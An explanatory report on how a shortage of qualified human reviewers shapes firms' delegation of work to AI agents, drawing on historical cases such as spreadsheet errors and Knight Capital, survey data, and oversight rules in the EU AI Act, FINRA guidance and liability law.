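The director would tell a pollster that the firm gives 30 percent of its invoices to an agent and that a person checks every invoice the agent handles. Agents actually handle half of the invoices, and about a quarter of those go unchecked. The shortage has still slowed delegation, since agents would otherwise handle all 1,000 invoices, but it has slowed it less than the director thinks.

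The director's figures for invoices would be right if the clerks had only used chatbots to word their emails to suppliers. Official figures therefore understate autonomy more when employees use more unapproved agents, but the number of these agents is the least well-measured part of shadow AI.

Official figures can also overstate growth when hidden use comes into the open. If the director discovers the clerks' agents and approves them, the firm's recorded use will jump from 300 invoices to 500 in a day, although the agents are doing the same work as before. Some of the rapid growth in official adoption between 2022 and 2024 may have been hidden use that firms discovered and approved.

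## What happened when earlier computing outran the people who could manage it?

Hidden AI use has precedents. By 1980, office workers were building their own computer systems because the computing department took too long, and they later made spreadsheets and bought online software in much the same way. These cases are old enough to show what went wrong and how long firms took to add controls. Economists found that many firms got little from their computers unless they managed people in a way that suited the technology. This finding is closer to the brake hypothesis.

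### Computers worked best in reorganized firms

In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) used data on American firms to test whether information technology goes together with new products and services and with a reorganized workplace in which employees and teams make more of the decisions. They found that the three were complements, meaning each was worth more to a firm that also had the others. Firms that made these changes also tended to employ more skilled people.

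Suppose a wholesaler gives its sales clerks a screen that shows each customer's payment record. Customers can get an answer at once if the clerks know how to judge a credit risk and are allowed to decide, but they still have to wait if every case goes to one credit manager, even though the firm has paid for the screens.

Managers surveyed for the 1999 version of the paper believed that IT gave their workers more autonomy and required more skill from them. This fits the idea that skill limits how much a firm can delegate, but these firms were delegating to people, not machines. *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* notes that the 2002 paper is mainly about the demand for skilled labor and treats productivity as a side topic.

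### What changed after an American takeover

After 1995, productivity growth sped up in America, largely in industries that make or heavily use IT, but not in Europe, where computers cost about the same. American firms might have benefited from their surroundings, such as a larger market or lighter regulation, or they might have managed the technology better. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) separated the two explanations by studying American-owned establishments in Britain, which operate in the same surroundings as British firms.

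In industries that use IT heavily, a 10 percent increase in IT capital per worker was associated with about 0.5 percent more output per worker at American-owned establishments, and about 0.1 percent more at those owned by British firms or by multinationals from other countries.

Bloom and colleagues tested whether American companies had simply bought British establishments that were already good with computers. They looked only at establishments that changed hands at some point. Those bought by Americans should have stood out before the sale if the buyers had picked the best users of IT, but only afterwards if American management made the difference. Comparing them with establishments bought by other multinationals helps to rule out the effect of being taken over by any large foreign company.

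The table shows how much more output went with 10 percent more IT capital than in establishments bought by British firms:

| | American buyer | Other multinational buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | −0.6% | −0.4% |
| First year after | +0.2% | −0.1% |
| Second and third years after | +0.6% | +0.1% |

Only the +0.6 percent is statistically distinguishable from zero. American buyers don't seem to have picked establishments that were already good with IT, though there were only 261 observations from before takeovers. The advantage took more than a year to appear, which suggests that the new owners needed time to reorganize. Even in the last row, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100 if there were no real difference between the two kinds of buyer.

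Bloom and colleagues used a survey of management at 720 firms in seven European countries to find out what American owners did differently. Interviewers asked open questions such as "can you tell me how you promote your employees?" and scored the answers without telling the managers they were being scored. The relevant scores covered hiring, promotion, rewards and dealing with poor performers. When the researchers controlled for these practices, the American advantage fell by more than half, and the rest was too small to distinguish from zero.

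Other kinds of management, including monitoring and setting targets, did not seem to matter in the same way. Other firms therefore probably lacked the ability to change who does which job more than they lacked the time to check people's work. IT also made some supervision easier. In banking, it let regional managers monitor branches from a distance, and banks needed far fewer managers in the branches.

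A lack of suitable management also reduced the benefit of IT more than it reduced its use. In industries that use IT heavily, British firms had about 29 percent less IT capital per worker than American-owned establishments of similar output, but their gain from adding more was about 75 percent smaller. Many firms evidently bought computers before they could use them well. They had less reason to wait than a firm considering a payment agent, because an underused computer wastes money but rarely causes payments to go to the wrong recipient.

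### When learning looks like falling productivity

Reorganizing a firm takes work that its accounts mostly don't record as investment. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that this distorts productivity statistics whenever a technology with many uses arrives. Firms first spend time and money on training, new procedures and other intangible assets. Official statistics count the cost of these assets but miss much of their value, so they understate productivity growth. Later, when firms benefit from the assets, the statistics overstate productivity growth.

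Suppose ten clerks process 1,000 invoices a month. Two of them spend a year redesigning the work and teaching the others, so output falls to 800 a month. Measured productivity drops by 20 percent, although the two clerks have made something valuable. The next year all ten process 1,300 a month. Measured productivity rises by 63 percent from the year before, but the office is only 30 percent more productive than it was before the redesign.

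Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after accounting for intangible assets related to computer hardware and software, American productivity was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. The 2018 version of the paper puts the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004. Official figures therefore understated annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points between those dates. The gap was still widening long after most offices had computers, so firms can take decades to adjust to a new technology.

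A firm that trains reviewers this year may seem to be getting poor results from its agents when it is preparing to use more of them. Penrose similarly argued that managers must take time from other work to train newcomers. The J-curve explains why benefits arrive late, but it doesn't explain why firms hold back, because the firms in the model invest heavily. Disappointing results can also mean that the project was a bad one.

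### An eight-month wait for a programmer

In the 1970s, an employee who wanted a new computer system usually had to ask the firm's computing department. Demand far exceeded what these departments could build. Alloway and Quillard (1983), in *User Managers' Systems Needs*, surveyed more than 500 managers and described their demand for new systems as overwhelming.

In *The Management of End User Computing*, Rockart and Flannery (1981) studied how employees at a large technology company they call APEX avoided waiting for the traditional programming group. Departments could rent time on a shared company computer and write their own programs in a quicker language, APL. One APL programmer said the traditional group would have taken at least eight months to start on a request. All of the roughly thirty users interviewed gave that group's slow response as a major reason for using the shared system,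 though they also liked being able to change their programs at any time.

The company had capped the number of professional programmers, but the cap did not apply to other departments, which hired outside help or retrained their own staff. The retrained staff kept titles such as "financial analyst" while working as full-time programmers. Use of the shared system grew by almost 25 percent a year, compared with 10 percent for the whole computing budget, and more than 3,000 people came to use it. Management had assumed that departmental budgets would limit this growth, but departments were willing to exceed them.

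APEX had standards for documenting programs, but they applied only to systems "critical to the business", and the user decided which systems were critical, so hardly anyone followed them. Salespeople's bonuses depended on regional sales targets set by a model that one employee had built and never documented. The developer of another undocumented system, which produced short-range forecasts, doubted that anyone could still make them by hand.

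This evidence that employees work around specialists who are in short supply is stronger than any yet available on hidden AI use. But the shortage was of specialists to write programs, not to review them. Employees who got programs written elsewhere lost the documentation and controls that professionals might have provided. Rockart and Flannery also mostly describe possible harms, such as salespeople being left without targets if an undocumented program failed, rather than losses that had already happened.

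The shared system grew from nothing in the early 1970s to a quarter of the company's computer operating costs by 1981, when management was only beginning to work out how to control it. Other firms were no further ahead. For *A Field Study of End User Computing* (1983), Benson interviewed users and computing staff at twenty locations in St. Louis in the winter of 1982–83, and found computing departments still trying to write policies as desktop computers arrived.

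Rockart and Flannery feared that firms would eventually overreact. They drew on an earlier theory by Gibson and Nolan that companies start with a few successful systems, let them multiply, impose strict controls, and then expand in a more orderly way. In the earlier wave of computing, top managers who thought costs were out of control had canceled many projects, including worthwhile ones. If firms treat agents the same way, a shortage of people to manage them might first lead to uncontrolled use and only later to restrictions, which could be harsher than if the firm had set sensible limits from the start.

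### The spreadsheets nobody tested

Spreadsheets made it even easier to work without specialists. An employee with a desktop computer could build a financial model without a programmer or rented time on a shared machine. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) cites one survey in which the average model had 6,000 cells, and another in which 42 percent of developers said the most senior user of their spreadsheet's data was their chief executive.

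Panko collected seven audits of spreadsheets in use. The auditors found errors in 24 percent of the 367 spreadsheets, but most of the spreadsheets came from a 1992 audit that reported only errors large enough to require extra tax. Audits from 1997 onward mostly used better methods, and they found errors in 91 percent of 54 spreadsheets. Such high rates are unsurprising because every additional cell is another chance for a mistake. If each cell has an independent 1 percent chance of containing a mistake, a spreadsheet with 100 cells has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one.

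Most of these mistakes are not disastrous. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheets under the American financial-reporting law of that name, reports that 94 percent of audited spreadsheets contained errors, but that only about 5 percent of spreadsheets had what one auditor called "show stopper" errors. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) says that many other errors are probably too small to change a decision. This may help explain why firms tolerated unreviewed spreadsheets for so long.

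More reviewers would have caught some of the errors. In experiments that Panko describes, people who inspected a spreadsheet cell by cell on their own found only about half of the errors, even when they had experience in building spreadsheets. Having people work together gave mixed results:

| Experiment | Working arrangement | Spreadsheets with errors | Correct spreadsheets per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
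| 1997 | Alone | 79% | 21 |
| 1997 | Groups of four | 64% | 9 |
| 2000 | Alone | 86% | 14 |
| 2000 | Groups of three | 27% | 24 |

In the 2000 experiment, groups produced a third as many spreadsheets per person but more correct ones. In the 1997 experiment, accuracy improved too little to make up for the lost output. The participants were students and there were few groups, so a firm could not use these figures to set staffing levels. But they do show that extra people are worth their cost only if they catch enough mistakes.

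Firms did not always see a need for reviewers. When one experiment asked developers how likely they were to have made an error, the median answer was 10 percent, but 86 percent of them had made one. A shortage of reviewers can slow a firm only if someone notices it. A manager who trusts a confident analyst won't notice, and so will neither hire more reviewers nor hold work back.

Firms also neglected controls that needed hardly any skilled labor. A common mistake is to type a number over a formula, which leaves a total that is right that day but doesn't update when it should the next month. One survey of an Australian mining company found this in about 30 percent of its spreadsheets. Locking the formula cells prevents it, but developers did so in half or fewer of the spreadsheets that researchers examined, which a lack of experts can't explain.

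By 2000, researchers had been studying spreadsheet errors for fifteen years. The studies of company practice that Panko cites, from 1987 to 1996, found few controls, most of them informal, and testing was still fairly rare. Firms' controls therefore lagged well over a decade behind their employees' use of spreadsheets, but the cost of the delay is unknown because nobody added up the losses.

### Buying software around the IT department

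Cloud software runs on a supplier's computers, so a department can start using it without asking anyone to install it. In 2013, NASA's Office of Inspector General found that several of the agency's centers had moved systems and data to public clouds without the knowledge or consent of the central chief information officer. The audit also found five cloud contracts that did not fully address the risks.

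Some of the people who bypassed central control were responsible for enforcing it locally. Nextgov's *NASA's fall from the cloud frontier* (2013) reported that only 3 of the 15 local information chiefs whom auditors surveyed thought they needed to coordinate with headquarters before moving to the cloud. NASA gave its new chief information officer more authority, but the Inspector General's 2017 audit still listed unapproved cloud services.

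Auditors found a similar problem at 18F, a technology unit the Obama administration had set up in the General Services Administration (GSA) to work like a startup. Nextgov's *Auditor Thrashes 18F for IT Security Vulnerabilities, 18F Staffers Shoot Back* (2017) reports that the unit had not sought approval for 100 of its 116 software tools. It had also signed $24.8 million in technology contracts, mostly for infrastructure, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The chief information officer told the auditors that he reviewed only the contracts people sent him. Even plenty of reviewers will miss much of what they should catch if people can avoid review by not asking for it.

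18F's staff replied that the auditors were confusing security with checking boxes. Lawfare's *Ignorance is Bliss* supports them, noting that the unapproved tools named in the audit were ordinary, widely used commercial products such as Hootsuite, which manages social media accounts. The approval process includes security, legal and accessibility reviews, according to GSA's Office of Inspector General, and may well be excessive for a program like that.

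Ordinary software can do damage if someone gives it the wrong permissions. 18F had connected the chat program Slack to GSA's Google Drives with full access. The Inspector General found that the vulnerability had existed since October 2015 and that an 18F supervisor discovered it in March 2016, then reported it to GSA's security chief five days later. MeriTalk reports that GSA later confirmed that personal information had been exposed to unauthorized users. In June 2016, after the main harm had occurred, GSA told staff that it would block several unapproved tools.

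It is unclear whether a shortage of reviewers caused the trouble at either agency. The audits describe weak authority and people who didn't think they needed permission. A faster approval process might have persuaded some to ask, but NASA's local information chiefs mostly saw no reason to.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

An automated system at Knight Capital, an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, caused heavy losses without anyone having to get around a gatekeeper. On August 1, 2012, Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million on the resulting positions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained how this happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

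The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg needed a count of the shares already traded in order to stop. In 2005, Knight moved the function that kept this count and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, a technician installing new software on the router's eight servers missed one. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, so when customers' orders arrived on August 1, they started Power Peg on the server that had been missed. Without the count, it kept sending orders after it should have stopped.

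The SEC identified several missing controls:

| Missing control | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| A second person to check the installation | Nobody noticed the server with the old code |
| Alerts that staff were expected to read | Staff did not act on 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened |
| A comparison of orders entering and leaving the router | The router kept sending orders that it had already filled |
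| A firm-wide limit that stops trading | Orders continued as the unwanted positions grew |
| Instructions for disconnecting a faulty system | Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading |

In one attempted repair, staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring program neither displayed the limit nor blocked orders that exceeded it, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. The router made about 1,500 trades a second, so adding more people to watch the screen would have made little difference unless one of them could switch the router off.

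A shortage of staff probably doesn't explain these failures. Checking one installation should not have taken a second technician long. One of Knight's trading groups already had a system that stopped trading automatically when losses passed a limit, so the firm knew how to do this. Knight also had people reviewing its controls, but they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. Eight senior employees and the chief executive believed that the firm complied with the SEC's rule on such controls.

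Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send mistaken orders. The rule requiring better controls had applied since July 2011, more than a year before the disaster. When the SEC announced the settlement in October 2013, it called the case the first enforcement action under the rule. The $12 million penalty was less than 3 percent of what Knight had already lost, so the firm had a strong financial reason to be careful even without the rule.

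### How far agents resemble these tools

Like spreadsheets, agents are cheap and easy to obtain, and they are easier to use in that they take instructions in ordinary language. Drawing on several companies, Rockart and Flannery estimated that 70 to 80 percent of users did no programming and relied on systems that others had built. With agents, far more employees can set up a system that their colleagues come to depend on, and they can still leave without telling anyone how it works.

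AI agents are also likely to cause delayed harm, as earlier systems did. The Power Peg fault went unnoticed for seven years, and the open Slack connection for about five months. An agent that records invoices in the wrong account may cause no trouble until the auditors arrive. Until then, the firm sees the time it has saved and has little reason to hire reviewers or restrict the agent. If an agent can make payments, a fault may stay hidden for months and then do its damage in minutes.

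The main difference between earlier tools and agents is that the earlier tools seldom chose their own actions. A spreadsheet does nothing until somebody uses its total, and that person has a chance to notice a mistake. Knight's router acted on its own, but it followed fixed rules, so a proper test in 2005 could have revealed the fault before it did any harm. An agent may handle the next invoice differently from the last, so passing a test once is weaker evidence of how it will behave next month. A firm can check a spreadsheet once and use it for years if nobody changes the formulas, but agents need more supervision as they do more work. A shortage of reviewers should therefore matter more for agents than it did for spreadsheets.

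Some of the missing supervision is now much easier to provide. Software could read 97 error messages before the market opened and alert a technician, and an agent could search thousands of spreadsheets for numbers typed over formulas. Firms would still have to use these checks, and many didn't lock their formula cells even though doing so took almost no effort.

These cases probably make uncontrolled use look more common than it was, because inspectors and regulators investigate failures. A brokerage that put off automated trading because it had too few technicians would not have attracted an SEC investigation. The economic studies have a different gap. Bloom and colleagues measured how much IT each firm had and what the firm gained from it, but not how often managers turned down projects because nobody could run them.

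## What happens when the law requires someone to supervise?

The rule that Knight Capital broke required brokers to have controls, but it didn't require anyone to look at each order. Other laws require people to oversee certain uses of AI. These laws should stop a firm that is short of reviewers from simply skipping the review, but most of them let the firm decide how much a person must check.

### When skipping a review is illegal

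The firm in the review-cost example had 1,000 possible actions worth $9 each and staff for only 300 reviews at $5 each. It earned the most, about $1,830, by delegating about 735 actions and leaving 435 of them unreviewed. If the law required a review of every delegated action, the firm could delegate only 300 and would earn $1,200. The shortage would then cut delegation by 70 percent instead of about a quarter.

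The firm would also have a reason to cheat. It could get back the missing $630 by falsely recording reviews of the other 435 actions. If it cares only about profit, the duty will slow it down only when the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is more than $630.

### Europe's duty starts in December 2027

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the best-known duty to supervise AI. The duty applies to "high-risk" systems, which are mainly those used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or judging whether a person can repay a loan, and those that serve as safety components of products such as medical devices. It would not normally cover an agent that processes supplier invoices.

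Article 14 requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, to a degree that fits the system's risks, autonomy and context. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

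The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The firm must suspend the system if it has reason to believe that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must generally keep the system's logs for at least six months. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the duty to monitor the system by following their existing governance rules.

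Neither article generally requires a person to check every decision, and Article 26 leaves firms free to organize their own resources. A lender with few qualified staff might therefore argue that having a competent person read one refusal in twenty is enough oversight. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Ten officers who can each check 20 matches a day could then clear only 100 a day, so a shortage of officers would directly limit how much the system could be used.

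None of these duties applies yet. In 2026, the European Union postponed those for sensitive uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not change the wording of either article, but it relaxed a broader duty to train staff. Firms must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

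High-risk systems already in use when the duties begin will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender could therefore try to avoid the duties by introducing its credit agent in November 2027. Suppliers often replace their models, so how well this works may depend on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

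### What American regulators ask for

American bank regulators' guidance on checking statistical models doesn't cover AI agents. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced new guidance in April from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on how banks should test, validate and monitor their models. Bank supervisors will not criticize banks for ignoring it. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank could have guidance for the statistical model that scores a loan applicant but none for the agent that reads the score and drafts the refusal.

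The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the general expectations for risk management at banks still apply to agents. The regulators also said they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents. Until they say more, a bank short of reviewers has to decide for itself how much checking is enough.

American brokerages have a firmer duty. FINRA, which oversees them, requires each one to have a supervisory system that is "reasonably designed" and suited to its business. FINRA's *GenAI* confirms that this requirement, Rule 3110, applies when firms use generative AI. FINRA suggests that firms using agents consider where to put a "human in the loop", how to track what agents do, and how to restrict them. It doesn't say which actions need a person's approval.

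Rule 3110 also requires a licensed supervisor to review all of a broker's securities transactions, but the notes to the rule let the firm focus on the riskiest ones instead of examining each in detail. Brokers developed this approach for human staff, but it could also let an agent make many trades that nobody reads. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes agents that execute trades with varying levels of human oversight.

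A broker can't be certain what "reasonably designed" means for an agent until a regulator examines a failure. A cautious firm might supervise more than the rule requires, while a bolder one could decide that sampling is reasonable because it has too few supervisors to do anything else.

### Two percent of British financial firms

The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the most detailed official survey of how much autonomy financial firms give to agents. (The FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, regulates financial firms' conduct.) Turner (2026), in *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?*, gives the results for the 105 firms that completed the full survey:

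| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except that some actions need approval | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Two percent of the 105 firms is about two firms. The survey was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* notes, so it may not represent the whole industry. The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also reported 2 percent, but that was the share of AI uses with fully autonomous decision-making, and most of those systems were not agents. The two figures therefore don't show that autonomy has stayed the same.

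We can also infer little about the unreviewed share from the 2 percent. An agent that may close any customer query under £50 is working within preset rules, but could close thousands that nobody reads. Its owner would belong in the second row of the table.

This may explain why another survey seems to contradict the regulators. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those firms, or about 58 percent of all firms surveyed, gave the agents autonomy. If "autonomy" includes acting within preset rules, the two surveys have similar results.

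Financial firms seem cautious about the most sensitive work. No more than 9 percent of the British firms used agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes, or planned to within the next year. In EY's survey of business and government leaders, 21 percent said their agents could already initiate financial transactions. The comparison is rough, because a bank usually moves its customers' money while a manufacturer pays its own bills. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report based on a *Financial Times* article, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself.

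Strict regulation can also permit autonomy, as it has in health care. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, software that examines eye photographs of people with diabetes and decides whether to refer them to a specialist, with no need for a clinician to interpret the images. In the maker's test of 900 patients, it correctly identified about 87 percent of those with more than mild eye disease and about 90 percent of those without. The regulator accepted one thorough test in place of a review of every patient, which is especially useful where eye specialists are scarce. But IDx-DR does one narrow task, and a similar test would be much harder to design for an agent that chooses its own steps.

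### Law, costly mistakes or old computers?

Older financial rules are a more likely explanation for the caution in British finance than laws written specifically for AI. The older rules make firms and their senior managers answer for what goes wrong, whatever technology was involved. The AI laws can't explain much of the caution, since the EU duties have not started, the American bank guidance excludes agents, and Britain has no equivalent of Article 14.

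How serious a mistake would be also matters. British financial firms use agents most for coding and office productivity, while 16 percent use them for automated messages to customers and at most 9 percent expect to use them for payments or trades. These are the same firms with the same regulators, so firm-wide regulation can't explain the difference. But the tasks with the most serious mistakes also tend to have the strictest rules, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the risk.

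In EY's survey, the share of organizations willing to let agents act without prior approval was 8 or 9 percentage points lower for regulatory filings than for payments. If firms considered only how hard a mistake is to reverse, they would likely be more cautious about payments, because a firm can usually correct a filing but may never recover a payment. Fear of the regulator probably explains part of the gap, though executives may also think that agents are worse at filings.

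Old computer systems may keep some firms from giving AI agents more autonomy. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's worldwide survey, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 21 percent of respondents fell into the higher-autonomy group. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* suggests that these are mostly fintechs, young financial companies that rely on technology, using products with regulatory rules and risk limits built in. Fintechs have fewer old systems than banks, but they also tend to have narrower, more repetitive tasks and may face lighter rules.

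A shortage of people who can check AI might also be a factor. In the British survey, 34 percent of respondents said that limited insight into outside suppliers' AI was a major constraint on using it. Only 24 percent claimed a deep understanding of these systems, according to 凤凰网, while 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. Being unable to check a supplier's AI evidently discourages some firms, but many use it anyway.

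### Reviewers who approve everything

One objection to a legal duty to supervise is that firms will appoint reviewers who approve everything. Those firms would then have records of supervision but just as much unchecked work.

Ben Green's 2022 study *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* makes the best-known case for this. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and compared their requirements with research on how people perform. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe, so agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have had to justify. If so, a duty to supervise could increase unsupervised use.

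Later evidence from lending and hiring supports the first part of Green's argument. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants were as likely to follow advice from an AI that discriminated as from one programmed to be fair. They worked in relevant jobs and had the power to disagree, so a shortage of staff or authority doesn't explain the result. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

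But discrimination is especially hard to catch, because each decision may look reasonable and the pattern appears only across many cases. Reviewers are probably better at catching errors visible in a single file, such as a salary with an extra zero.

A qualified person with a legal duty to check work may still skip even the simplest checks. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research, and a colleague signed the resulting court filing, which cited several cases that did not exist. The judge found that the colleague had read none of the cited cases, and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The colleague had the competence and authority to check the cases, and almost certainly the time, since looking them up would have taken a few minutes, but he had trusted the other lawyer, a coworker of many years.

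Financial firms' answers to the British survey also suggest that written rules for AI are more common than oversight in practice. Turner reports that 94 percent had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

Poor records can reduce a review to a formality even when the reviewer is conscientious. Han argues that approval becomes "performative" when an auditor cannot follow an agent's reasoning or reproduce its decision. For example, a loan officer who receives only "refuse, high risk" can sign or decline to sign, but has nothing to check.

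### Rules about time and competence

Defenders of mandatory oversight can reply that the law can also require the supervisor to be competent, have enough time, and be able to stop the system. The AI Act covers competence and the ability to stop the system. It doesn't mention time, although the "necessary support" in Article 26 might include it, and it sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee.

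Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for reducing automation bias unevenly between developers and the firms that use their systems. Making overseers aware of the bias seems a weak remedy for approval fatigue, because someone who has to approve 500 requests in a morning may understand the bias and still not read them.

American law on cervical cancer screening shows what a stricter rule could look like. In 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked laboratory staff were missing cancers, Congress called for limits on their workload. A screener may now examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and must take at least eight hours to examine that many, an average of just under five minutes per slide. A laboratory with five screeners can therefore examine at most 500 slides a day, and has to hire more screeners if it wants to exceed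 that. It must also have someone re-examine at least a tenth of the cervical cases that screeners judged negative.

A similar cap on loan decisions would mean that a shortage of reviewers limits how much a bank can delegate to agents. The cap would have to vary with the work, because agents' tasks differ far more than slides do, and a cap set too low would keep useful agents idle. A cap also can't make reviewers pay attention. To do that, a firm or its regulator could slip known errors into the queue. If a bank adds 20 faulty applications a month and a reviewer approves all 20, the bank knows the reviewer isn't catching those errors, even if the approval records look good.

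Green proposes that a government agency should have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that any proposed human oversight works. Applied to firms, this rule would hold back agents wherever nobody had evidence that people could supervise them. It would restrict even firms with plenty of reviewers if those reviewers couldn't find the errors.

### Who pays when an agent errs?

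Liability differs from a duty to supervise because it can make a firm pay for harm regardless of who checked the work. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Air Canada had to pay about C$800, and it would have owed the same amount if an employee had approved the chatbot's answers without reading them.

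Liability for harm has an advantage over a rule that requires a reviewer, because a firm can satisfy the rule with a reviewer in name only. A firm that must pay for harm benefits from reviews only if they prevent some of it. The drawback is that liability applies only after someone has been harmed, noticed the harm, and proved where it came from.

The supplier of an AI agent may have to pay for harm the agent causes, even when another firm was using it. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which an American judge allowed a job applicant to pursue the claim that a supplier of screening software had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide who was liable. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product can claim from its maker without proving negligence. The directive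 covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so a business owed money could not claim under it if the payment went to someone else.

Managers may also be responsible for agents they don't know about. Blycha and colleagues argue that directors must take reasonable steps to inform themselves, so they ought to foresee harm from unapproved agents. A director who accepts this has a reason to look for such agents. It is still an open question whether the firm that deploys an agent should be strictly liable, meaning liable even if it took all reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage firms from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

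Insurers have started to protect themselves against claims over generative AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report in which Gallagher Re and MIT found that lawsuits over generative AI in the United States grew by 978 percent from 2021 to 2025, and that standard policies leave significant gaps. The growth rate is so high partly because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London instead offer cover, through a company called Armilla, for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

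Neither product directly rewards supervision. Verisk's exclusions can apply whether or not a person read the AI's output, while Armilla's cover depends on how well the AI performs. General liability policies would rarely pay for a misdirected payment anyway, because they mainly cover injury and damaged property. An uninsured firm bears more of the cost of its agents' mistakes, so it has more reason to review their work. A small company has less reason to do so if a large claim would bankrupt it, because the victims would bear the rest of the loss.

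An insurer could in principle base a firm's premium on the share of actions that go unreviewed. With the figures from the review-cost example, the expected harm is about $0.38 per action when 8 percent of actions go unreviewed, and $3.50 when half do. A premium that rose with expected harm would give the firm a reason to hire reviewers before anything went wrong. To set that premium, the insurer would need to test how many errors the reviewers catch instead of counting approvals.
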